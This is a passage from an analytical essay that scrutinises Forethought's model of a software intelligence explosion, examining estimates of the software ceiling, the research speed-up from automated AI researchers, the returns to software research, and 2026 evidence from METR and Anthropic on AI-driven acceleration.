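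Cutting the top of the range from 14 to 10 removes an extreme case, but it also lowers the expected gain a hundredfold. The total would reach 14 only if all seven gains were at the top of their ranges. If each gain could fall anywhere in its range, independently of the others, the total would average 9 and would be between 6.7 and 11.3 nine times out of ten. The range of 4 to 10 has an average of 7. The seven guesses are probably not independent, since they came from the same interviews and reviewers. That would spread the total more widely but is not a reason to lower the average, so the only reason to lower it is the double-counting.

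Some double-counting is likely. Too little data and irrelevant data both describe a brain that hasn't had enough useful experience, and curating better data would fix part of each. If some people are more intelligent because their brains learn better, then human variation overlaps with the learning algorithm. The physical constraints also overlap with it, since one of their main effects is to rule out better algorithms. Coordination differs from the other gains because it makes a team more capable without reducing the compute needed to train any member. Whether all these gains are worth four orders of magnitude is a matter of judgement, and Davidson and Houlden do not break the figure down.

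Other Forethought papers give slightly different totals. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) starts from a hypothetical GPT-6 trained with 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming that compute grows as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The gap to the brain is then 5 orders of magnitude, and adding the same 4 to 10 beyond it gives 9 to 15, or about 12 in the middle. The difference from Davidson and Houlden's 11 comes entirely from the larger training run. The summary of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives about 13, but the paper's body and tables give 12, with 5 to reach the brain and about 7 beyond it. The summary also equates the software gain with about four jumps the size of GPT-2 to GPT-3, at three orders of magnitude each, which again makes 12. The 13 therefore looks like a slip or a leftover from an earlier version, and it shouldn't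 count as a separate estimate.

### Does evolution's search belong in the cost?

A newborn's brain has a structure and a way of learning that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. The estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime doesn't include the computation that evolution took. Cotra treats this as a separate anchor, with a median of around 10⁴¹ FLOP. She assumes that some 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each with about the computing power of a nematode worm. If 10⁴¹ FLOP were the right figure for human intelligence, ASARA's training would already be 13 orders of magnitude more efficient, and the comparison with humans would show no room for improvement.

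The lifetime figure is still the better choice for estimating a ceiling, because a good learning algorithm only has to be found once. Each training run can reuse it, just as each baby doesn't need to repeat evolution. The genome has 10⁹ bits, or one for every 100,000 synapses, so it can't specify many of the connections individually. Most of the detail has to come from development and experience. If evolution had handed down most of what an adult knows, the lifetime figure would leave out most of the training, and the objection would be stronger.

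The difficulty of the search affects whether researchers could ever reach the ceiling, but not where it is. The human brain shows that learning at 10²⁴ FLOP is possible, but not that anyone with a fixed stock of chips can discover how to do it. AI researchers can reason about designs, which evolution couldn't, and they can start from algorithms that already work. If they still needed a great many large experiments, software progress could stall far below the ceiling.

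### Better AI for the same compute, or the same AI for less?

Developers can use a gain in efficiency to save compute or to train a more capable system. While progress is smooth, forecasters can treat these uses as interchangeable, but near the limits they differ. Compute savings must eventually stop, since nobody could train a human-level AI with the compute that GPT-4 uses to process a single piece of text. Gains in capability have no such obvious limit.

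Davidson and Houlden therefore say that their ceiling applies to gains in capability. They expect much less room to reduce the compute needed to train a system of a given capability. Starting from ASARA's 10²⁸ FLOP, a reduction of 16 orders of magnitude would mean training a human-level researcher with 10¹² FLOP, which the chip in Carlsmith's comparison could perform in a hundredth of a second. A capability gain of 16 orders is less far-fetched. It would let a company use the same 10²⁸ FLOP to train the system that today's methods would produce with 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

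But several of the estimates behind the ceiling measure how much compute could be saved at a given level of ability. The undertraining calculation estimates how little compute a network could use to match the brain, and the gap between ASARA and the brain is also a difference in compute at equal ability. Translating these savings into gains in capability requires assuming that more effective compute keeps increasing ability at the same rate, far beyond the human level. Davidson and Houlden explicitly make this assumption for the whole simulation. If ability instead levelled off, software could become many orders of magnitude more efficient and still produce systems only modestly better than ASARA.

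Davidson and Houlden offer one reason to doubt their own range, that nobody has seen gains of this size in AI. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and found no example of a much larger gain over any period. In an online discussion of the paper, the researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out that savings like these, measured at a fixed level of ability, should be smaller than the gains that matter for the ceiling. Davidson agreed that this weakens the historical case against a distant ceiling. A better test would be to train the best model that current methods allow with GPT-2's original compute, then estimate how much compute 2019 methods would have needed to match it, but Davidson knew of no such data.

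### Is the range too narrow?

Finnveden also added up the seven upper estimates and got 14 orders of magnitude, not the 12 the paper had originally stated. Davidson corrected the sum but kept the upper end at 10, so he was now cutting four orders of magnitude instead of two, with no new argument for the extra two. Finnveden didn't find 14 extreme, since the estimate concerns what arbitrarily advanced technology could do, and there are few precedents to judge that by. As an example of a very large improvement, he mentioned that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005.

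Davidson replied that transistors started out far worse than what evolution had already produced, so they don't show how far a technology can get beyond a brain. He suggested energy efficiency as a closer comparison. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Forethought puts the physical limit for ordinary computing at about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, assuming that each 8-bit operation erases about ten bits. The brain is therefore almost six orders of magnitude from the limit. This shows that evolution can leave a gap of that size in hardware, though the result can't be carried over to learning.

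Another reader made the more basic objection that the paper has no argument against a better learning algorithm being worth a factor of 300 or 3 million, instead of 3 to 30. Known physical limits hardly restrict the factor. The reader thought the equations and simulations would make people overestimate the evidence for the result.

Davidson largely accepted the point about the range. He said the item for the learning algorithm was essentially a catch-all for other possible improvements and was "especially ungrounded". He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess the numbers, then had others review the guesses. He agreed that the true uncertainty was much greater than the simulation allowed for, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. When he raised the upper end of the range for gains beyond the brain from 10 orders of magnitude to 16, the chance of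 ten years of AI progress in one year rose by roughly ten percentage points. He also thought a week of research and interviews could substantially improve the estimate.

He disagreed that the paper had no evidence about the ceiling, because the gap between ASARA and the brain could have turned out much larger or smaller, and readers can check the reasoning behind items such as undertraining and irrelevant data. He thought even the plain guesses were some evidence, since the interviews could have turned up no large improvements over the brain but turned up several. He added that ten orders of magnitude is more than many technologies have gained, so returns could well fall too low for acceleration before software improved that much, wherever the ceiling is.

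The critics mostly argue for a higher upper end, and their case is the stronger one, since nothing in the paper rules out 20 or more orders of magnitude. The lower end is also less certain than it looks, because it includes a gain from each of the seven items and a factor of 10 from undertraining, which may not apply to brains at all. Only the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between ASARA and human learning are supported by a working example. Someone who accepts that part and doubts the rest could put the ceiling as close as two orders of magnitude away, which would limit even a strong feedback loop to a hundredfold gain.

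## How much would progress speed up when AI takes over the research?

The initial speed-up largely determines how soon software could reach its ceiling. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, every doubling time is proportional to the first, so doubling the initial speed-up halves the length of the explosion. The total improvement stays the same, because the number of doublings depends on the ceiling and on r.

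But many forecasts are about how much progress would fit into one year, and that amount does change. The table uses the earlier example of a ceiling 60 doublings away, with r starting at 1.2 and p at 0.3.

| Initial speed-up | First doubling | First ten doublings | Doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 weeks | 13 months | 9 |
| 8 | 11 days | 3.3 months | 30 |
| 32 | 3 days | 25 days | 41 |

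Raising the speed-up from 2x to 8x adds 21 doublings to the first year, but raising it from 8x to 32x adds only 11 more, because software gets so close to its ceiling that each further doubling takes months.

### What five researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies of each employee, thinking 30 times as fast, had taken over their company, as in the simulation's definition of ASARA. Each researcher estimated how long a given amount of progress would then take, such as ten years' worth at the normal pace. Their answers implied that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean (the average suited to multiples) of 5.

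Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so they double the overall speed-up of 5 to get 10 for software alone. Strictly, the figure should be 9, because if compute keeps contributing its half at the old pace, software has to progress nine times as fast as before for the average of the two to be 5.

The researchers also disagreed about whether progress would speed up or slow down after the first jump. One expected it to speed up, with three normal years of progress taking two years and 30 taking ten. Another expected it to slow down, with three years of progress taking less than four months but ten taking three or four years. These answers are averages over long periods, so they mix the initial speed-up with any later acceleration or slowing. The simulation already covers those later changes through r.

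The interviewers then asked about four sources of gain one at a time: experiments without bugs, better experiment design, smaller experiments, and better allocation of people and chips. This gave a higher geometric mean of 14, or 28 for software, but the researchers' estimates varied widely. One researcher's four gains multiply to 1.5 at most, although the same person expected three years of progress in one year. Another's multiply to at least 400. These products are only a rough guide, because most of the figures refer to the experimental part of a project.

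Most of the researchers did agree that the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. With more labour, a lab could get more out of each experiment, for example by watching it constantly and stopping it early if it was failing. The lab could also run many more small experiments, where writing the code is often the slow part. But some methods don't work at small scale. One researcher suggested that training GPT-2 on human ratings of its answers might not improve it, even though this works for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

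The figures of 10 and 28 are probably too high for the simulation. The interviewers found the five interviewees through their own professional contacts, and Forethought thinks the five best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The interviewees also assumed that compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, while the simulation holds it fixed.

### Estimates from compute and labour

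The AI 2027 team considered how a shortage of compute would limit the speed-up. If a company has 900 times as much research labour and no new chips, each worker has 1/900 as much compute as before. Researchers the team interviewed thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. From this and a few other assumptions, the team estimated that ASARA would speed up progress by a factor of 21.

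The 40% figure would give a much larger speed-up by itself. If every tenfold cut in compute leaves a worker at 60% of the previous pace, a 900-fold cut leaves 22%, and 900 times the labour at 22% of the pace would make progress about 200 times faster. Crowding could explain most of the difference, since the simulation's crowding parameter of 0.6 would reduce 200 to 24. The extrapolation is the weakest part of this calculation, because researchers may know what working with a tenth of their usual compute is like, but nobody has worked with a nine-hundredth.

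Greenblatt and Lifland reverse the question by asking how much slower an AI company would progress if it had 30 times fewer researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly. Someone who thinks the company would barely progress should expect ASARA to speed up progress a lot. Davidson and Houlden conclude from this exercise only that ASARA would bring "a big multiplier", and they don't give a number.

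They also calculate the speed-up from their growth law. For the 30-fold increase in the number of researchers, both the crowding parameter (0.6) and the labour share (0.5) apply:

30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 30^0.3 ≈ 2.8

Faster thinking causes no crowding, because a quick researcher doesn't duplicate anyone else's work. Only the labour share applies:

30^0.5 ≈ 5.5

Multiplying the two gives a speed-up of about 15.

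This result depends heavily on the exponents, which are guesses. With a labour share of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same calculation gives 5, and with 0.7 it gives 45. The calculation also assumes a larger benefit from fast thinking than the simulation does. The simulation applies the crowding parameter to all research labour, and 900^0.3 is only 7.7. Neither includes the cap from scarce compute that some Epoch AI researchers expect.

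### Why Forethought chose eight

The four estimates for ASARA are therefore 10, 15, 21 and 28. AI 2027's analysis of particular gains gives 5 for a weaker system and 417 for a stronger one. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, which is lower than all four estimates for ASARA. They treat each doubling within the range as equally likely, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 has the same 25% probability as one between 16 and 32. A speed-up above 10, the lowest of the four estimates, has a probability of about 42%.

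They deliberately chose low values because companies will first have AI systems weaker than ASARA, which will already speed up software research and find many of the easier improvements. ASARA would then make less difference than the estimates suggest.

The same point is an objection to the whole simulation. If ASARA could make progress 30 times faster, the systems just before it might already have made it 10 times faster. Software would then be nearer its ceiling when the simulation begins, and r would be lower, so the simulation would overestimate the explosion. At the median values, r falls from 1.2 to zero over 11 orders of magnitude, or by about 0.11 for each. If earlier AI used up two more orders of magnitude than expected, r would start just below 1, and progress would slow down from the first day. Davidson and Houlden already allow for about three orders of magnitude between 2025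 and full automation, so only gains beyond those would make the simulation overestimate the explosion.

They reply with a second version of the simulation, in which the boost from AI builds up over five years, starting at 10%. They say their main conclusions still hold. But because this version begins earlier, they also gave it a higher r and a more distant ceiling, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using up the easy gains early. The objection is mostly about timing, though, because gains that AI finds before full automation still improve software. Those gains come more gradually and give people more time to react.

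### How much AI had sped up Anthropic by late 2026

How much this matters depends on how much AI has already accelerated research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has pointed out that public benchmarks can't measure that acceleration. The evidence therefore has to come from inside AI companies. The most detailed outside investigation so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI.

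According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had risen on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

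Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up had been rising towards 2x. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), cites two system cards, the documents that Anthropic publishes with new models. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5x or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x in the card for a Haiku model. Including newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9x. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

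In August, Anthropic publicly said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that a private version of the same report had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

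The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR guessed AI accounts for perhaps 80% of this acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. These two judgements allow a rough comparison with Forethought's numbers. If compute still contributes its half at the old pace, software progress must triple for total progress to double. If AI is responsible for 80% of that increase, AI alone makes software progress about 2.6 times as fast. METR's wider range of a 1.3- to 3-fold speedup in total progress corresponds to a 1.6- to 5-fold speedup in software progress from all causes.

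So AI that can't yet replace researchers may already speed up progress by an amount within the range that Forethought gives for AI that can replace them. The comparison is loose because it covers one company and uses a later baseline than Forethought's, which is 2020 to 2024. Extra compute for experiments, rather than for training, might also have contributed to the speed-up.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say exactly how much.

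### Measures of the work AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index in September 2026 of how much of the company's research AI carries out. The index is based on internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervised. In August, Claude did at least large parts under close direction in over 90% of the work, and it did none of the work fully autonomously.

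The index rose from 1% to 26% in six months, but it doesn't measure the speed of research. If Claude took over a quarter of the tasks while researchers still spent most of their time waiting for experiments, the index would rise but the pace of progress would hardly change.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher than any estimate of overall progress. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, described by gentic.news, the median respondent reported producing about four times their usual output with Claude Mythos Preview. By the time of METR's assessment, people using the company's most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

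There is good reason to distrust such answers. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, criticised the company's survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people judge their own speed-up poorly. Controlled experiments avoid self-assessment but can underestimate the speed-up. In a study of software developers described by METR (2026), participants chose which tasks to submit, knowing they might have to do some without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The study therefore missed some of the tasks where AI saves the most time.

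Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and had three AI models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates on 8% of their working days, compared with 2% a year earlier. The 2% is only two days out of 101. The share was 1% in the last quarter of 2025, so nearly all the growth came in 2026. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have written less code or different code.

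### From partial to full automation

Speeding up one part of a process helps only until another part limits the overall speed, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human review has already become the constraint as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If humans still had to do a tenth of the work at the old pace, research could never go more than ten times faster, however quickly AI did the rest. Full automation would remove that limit, so progress could jump by more than the earlier trend suggested.

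The same law makes it hard to infer research speed from the amount of code written. Thomas Kwa, whose colleagues at METR don't all agree with him, starts from the case in which work other than coding strictly limits output. If that work takes half of a researcher's time and can't go any faster, the amount of useful code could at most double, even if writing code took no time. If the amount of code more than doubles, either AI is also helping with the other work, or people are writing code they previously wouldn't have thought worth the effort.

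Partial automation can in principle test the exponents behind the estimate of 15, by showing how much a known increase in labour speeds up progress. Suppose Anthropic's researchers really are 12 times as productive. Davidson and Houlden's exponents imply that software progress should be 2.1 times faster if the gain works like extra staff (12^0.3), and 3.5 times faster if it works like faster thinking (12^0.5). The rough figure of 2.6 falls between the two. If the same relationship held up to 900 times the labour, full automation would make software progress about 14 times faster, close to Forethought's 15.

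This agreement means little while nobody knows how much more productive the researchers really are. If they are only four times as productive, labour must matter much more to give the same 2.6 figure, and full automation would speed up progress more than 100-fold. The 12-fold figure is also for the newest internal model, while the index measures progress over a year in which staff mostly had weaker models. Using the year's average gain, which would be lower, would also raise the projected speed-up.

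Scarce compute could reduce the speedup. If labour grows 12-fold and compute stays the same, each unit of labour has a twelfth as much compute, and ASARA's 900-fold increase would leave it with a nine-hundredth. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. If experiments became the main constraint somewhere between 12 and 900 times the labour, full automation would speed up research much less than the progress of 2026 seems to suggest.

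## How strong are the returns to software research?

After the initial jump, progress keeps getting faster only if the returns to software research, r, are above 1. Published estimates of r range from about 0.3 to 3.5. Nearly all of them are the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. They differ mainly in what counts as input and in how much of the progress is attributed to compute.

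### Estimates from vision, chess and other software

In computer vision, training efficiency doubled about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. The number of researchers publishing in the field doubled about every 13 months. Efficiency therefore doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers, which makes r about 1.4.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, made this calculation for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), SAT solvers (which check whether a logical formula can be true), and linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of constraints). They also fitted Jones's growth law to data from each field and from the chess engine Stockfish.

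| Field | r by simple division | r from the fitted law | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Chess | 2.4 | 0.8 | about 0.6–1.1 |

A field can have a high r without progressing quickly. SAT solvers took two years to double in efficiency, but the number of people researching them took about eight years to double, so a small increase in researchers went with a large gain. The two-year figure is rough because Erdil and colleagues based it on another paper's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and assumed that hardware had doubled every two years.

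Every field except chess has only one data point, its average rate of progress over several years. Before using that data point, Erdil and colleagues allowed r to be almost anything from 0.03 to 37, so the ranges in the table are much narrower than the one they started with. But one data point isn't enough to tell whether Jones's law fits the field, and if it doesn't, the ranges mean little.

The chess data are much better, with 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, and dividing the first by the second gives r = 2.4. The fitted value is only 0.83. The two differ because division is reliable only once both growth rates have become steady. At r = 0.83, 23% annual growth in testing could sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency, so on this estimate Stockfish's 55% pace could not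 have continued. The same could be true of the other four fields, where the data are too sparse to check.

It is hard even to establish that more research caused the progress. When Erdil and colleagues applied their method to the productivity of the US economy, they estimated r at about 0.25, but they couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. For chess software, the effect is statistically significant, but developers may have run more tests because progress already looked promising.

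Epoch AI's summary of its results, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, puts the most weight on chess. The researchers thought it very plausible that r exceeds 1 for software, but did not see strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone. Forethought starts from the estimate for computer vision, which it calls the highest-quality and most relevant. Vision research resembles today's AI research more closely, since both involve training large neural networks. But the chess estimate measures the compute needed to run a program, which is closer to what determines how many AI researchers can run on a fixed stock of chips.

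### Forethought's route from 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden turn the vision estimate into one for automated AI research in five steps.

| Adjustment | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None (computer vision) | 1.4 | Average growth of efficiency and of researchers |
| Better training makes AI more capable | 2.8 | Small experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Developers also improve models after training | 4 | Judgement |
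| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| Hardware stays at the same scale | 1.7 | Two measurements of progress in image recognition |
| Returns fall before full automation | 1.2 | An assumed ceiling and a recent trend |

The first adjustment converts training efficiency into the simulation's measure of software, which treats greater ability as extra copies of the AI. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, and Davidson and Houlden choose 2.

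Newer figures suggest a lower number. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They cite research implying that each point is equivalent to having 16% to 35% more copies. A gain of 4.5 points is then equivalent to between one and two doublings of the number of copies, so Forethought's 2 is at the top of the range. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this research is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks and models.

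The second adjustment accounts for fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting, which the vision data omit. These can make an AI think faster as well as better, but the gains from them may run out if the underlying model stays the same. The factor used here is 1.45, near the middle of the range from 1 to 2 that Davidson thought could be right in an earlier discussion.

The third adjustment lowers r because researchers have been able to run more small experiments every year, which they couldn't do on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter, arguing that the most important experiments are about as large as a leading model's training run. Those training runs have grown along with the supply of compute, so the number of full-scale experiments a company can run hasn't risen.

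Growing hardware has also let researchers look for algorithms at untried scales, where gains may have been easier to find. To remove this effect, Davidson and Houlden use OpenAI's measurement of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition fell. Efficiency doubled every 16 months by this measure, compared with every 9 months in Epoch AI's data, so they multiply r by 9/16.

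The last adjustment applies the simulation's steady decline in r to the years before full automation. If software starts ten orders of magnitude below its ceiling and advances three of them by 2030, r falls by 30%.

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three on either side of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden treat each doubling of r within this range as equally likely, which gives a probability of about 58% that r starts above 1. The range has to be wide because the adjustments are large. The two upward adjustments together multiply r by 2.9 and the three downward ones by 0.3, so the final 1.2 is close to the original 1.4 only because they nearly cancel.

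Changing a single step can determine whether progress accelerates. If improvements after training added nothing, r would be 0.8. If a doubling of training efficiency were worth 1.7 doublings of copies, r would be 1.0, and if it were worth only one, 0.6. Without the reduction for experimental compute, r would be 1.6. Starting from the chess estimate and keeping every step the same would give 0.7, although Davidson and Houlden chose the steps with vision in mind.

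They also check their estimate by counting only reductions in the cost of running AI, which avoids converting ability into copies. A fourfold gain in training efficiency makes a model of the same ability between two and four times cheaper to run, so they reduce their estimate of r from 1.4 to about 1. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for other ways of running models cheaply, such as storing their numbers less precisely or sending easy tasks to smaller models. They conclude that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even without gains in ability. But this check leaves out all three downward adjustments made to the main estimate. Applying them would reduce the range to between 0.3 and 0.6, so the case for r above 1 depends on AI becoming more capable.

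### How fast is software improving now?

The vision data end in 2022, and language models now matter much more. Estimates of their yearly software progress have risen. Cunningham and colleagues list a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues of 3 times a year for the main phase of training, a 2025 estimate of 3.5 times for all software, and a February 2026 estimate of 10 times. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated about 6 times a year, with a range from 1 to 50.

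In the same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, estimated that catch-up progress cuts the compute needed to match an existing AI ability by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Developers who are catching up can learn from the systems that got there first, which is impossible at the frontier, so these figures are a poor guide to how fast an explosion could push the frontier forward.

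The choice of rate affects r less than the spread of rates suggests, because r depends on the number of doublings. The table below converts the rates to r, assuming, as Cunningham and colleagues do, that research effort triples every year. The last column also assumes that half of research input is labour and that compute stays fixed. Neither column includes Forethought's adjustment for greater ability.

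| Software progress a year | r if labour and compute both grow | r if only labour grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 50-fold | 3.6 | 1.8 |

Going from 3-fold to 10-fold progress doubles r, and the full range from 1-fold to 50-fold corresponds to an r between zero and 3.6. The range is so wide partly because companies have published little about the compute used to train models since 2024, so outsiders can't tell how much of a new model's ability came from better software.

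It would also be a mistake to combine the newest rate of progress with an old rate of research growth. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI labour is now adding a lot to research effort, some of the faster progress comes from that added effort, and r has risen less than the table suggests.

### How much credit belongs to compute?

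Greenblatt estimated the returns directly from language models. He assumed that software improved 3.5-fold a year while AI companies' hardware grew fourfold and their labour, after allowing for crowding, grew 1.6-fold. He guessed that researchers would work 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which gives compute a share of 0.4 in research. From these figures he calculated that doubling labour would multiply the pace of software progress by 2.3, more than the factor of 2 that an explosion requires. If researchers would instead work three times more slowly, the factor would be 1.56, which is too low.

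Greenblatt has since accepted that his method was wrong, and these two figures are not values of r. He divided one year's progress by one year's growth in inputs, so his answer depended on the length of the period. Measuring the same trends over six months would have given 1.87 instead of 2.3 and reversed the conclusion. Another researcher in the discussion redid the calculation with growth rates and got an r of 0.9, which Forethought's adjustment for ability doubles to 1.8. The same corrections give an r of 0.7 for the pessimistic case, or 1.4 with the adjustment.

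Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 estimates, and Parker Whitfill later argued that compute accounts for more of the progress in software. They used OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when its spending on compute rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They estimated that two thirds of research spending goes to compute, so total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software improved about threefold a year, which makes r just under 1 when labour and compute grow together. If compute stops growing, only labour, with its one-third share, still adds to research input, and r falls to about 0.3. Dividing by three also brings their estimates from published papers below 1, including one for language models that had been clearly above it.

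The two-thirds figure is a share of spending, so it measures the importance of compute only if companies divide their budgets well. A company that gets more progress from its last dollar of compute than from its last dollar of salaries should move money to compute until the last dollar of each yields the same progress. The shares of spending then match the contributions to progress. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if companies misjudge how much progress each yields, the shares reflect only what the companies believe.

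Forethought reduces r by a quarter to account for fixed compute, which looks small. In its growth law, compute makes up half of research input, so if compute and labour had grown equally fast, holding compute fixed would halve r. A reduction of a quarter is right only if the relevant compute had grown a third as fast as labour. That is possible if what matters is the number of full-scale experiments, which hasn't grown. Reducing r by half instead of a quarter would make Forethought's final estimate 0.8.

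Ho and Whitfill's 0.3 isn't directly comparable with Forethought's 1.2 because it leaves out the extra ability that better training brings. Applying Forethought's factor of 2 for that ability would raise 0.3 to about 0.6, and assuming 10-fold yearly progress instead of threefold would raise it further to 1.3. So someone who accepts Ho and Whitfill's large share for compute could still expect an explosion, but only if they also accept both the faster progress and the factor of 2.

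Ho and Whitfill also doubt the data on research input. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a technique from computer vision that made very deep networks trainable. Counting only OpenAI's staff and chips misses the academic research that OpenAI uses. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress and assumed it was constant, although models that reason at length before answering may have recently accelerated it.

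They are most sceptical of Jones's law itself. Jones devised it for an economy in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, while an explosion would multiply research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years. The law has two problems that better data on past research would not fix. It puts no limit on how much work can happen at once, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time to run. It also gives no way to compare the gain from a cleverer researcher with the gain from an extra one.

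### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments. One would randomly give researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each improves software, which would measure the importance of compute without inferring it from companies' budgets. Another would test whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, a company could make a lot of progress with small experiments. Others would measure how much software progress comes from better algorithms and how much from better training data. Ho and Whitfill think an explosion would be less likely if most past gains came from data.

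Only a few companies could test anything at the scale of a leading model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper substitutes. A company could vary the amount of AI labour given to a project instead of reassigning people, or ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. The answers would be guesses, but comparing a manager's answers across the three cases would show what share of progress that manager attributes to compute.

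One existing experiment measures how quickly AI agents run out of improvements. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small public language model, and compared their costs with those of human contributors, who need roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% gain. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found their first gains cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. These results come from a single run, and they show the returns to spending more on one generation of AI, whereas an explosion would depend on each new generation finding improvements the last one missed.

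Amdahl's law applies within training too, if AI can improve only some parts of it. Suppose training requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Even if the second needed no compute at all, training would only become twice as efficient. Progress could look explosive for a while and then stop until AI learned to improve the first process too. Some components also have little room to improve. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches 50% of the chip's capacity, it can't improve more than twofold.

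### Gains that appear only at larger scale

In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that software progress depends on how much compute a developer uses. For the main phase of training, they estimated that efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models. Some new algorithms seem to help a lot in large training runs but little in small ones.

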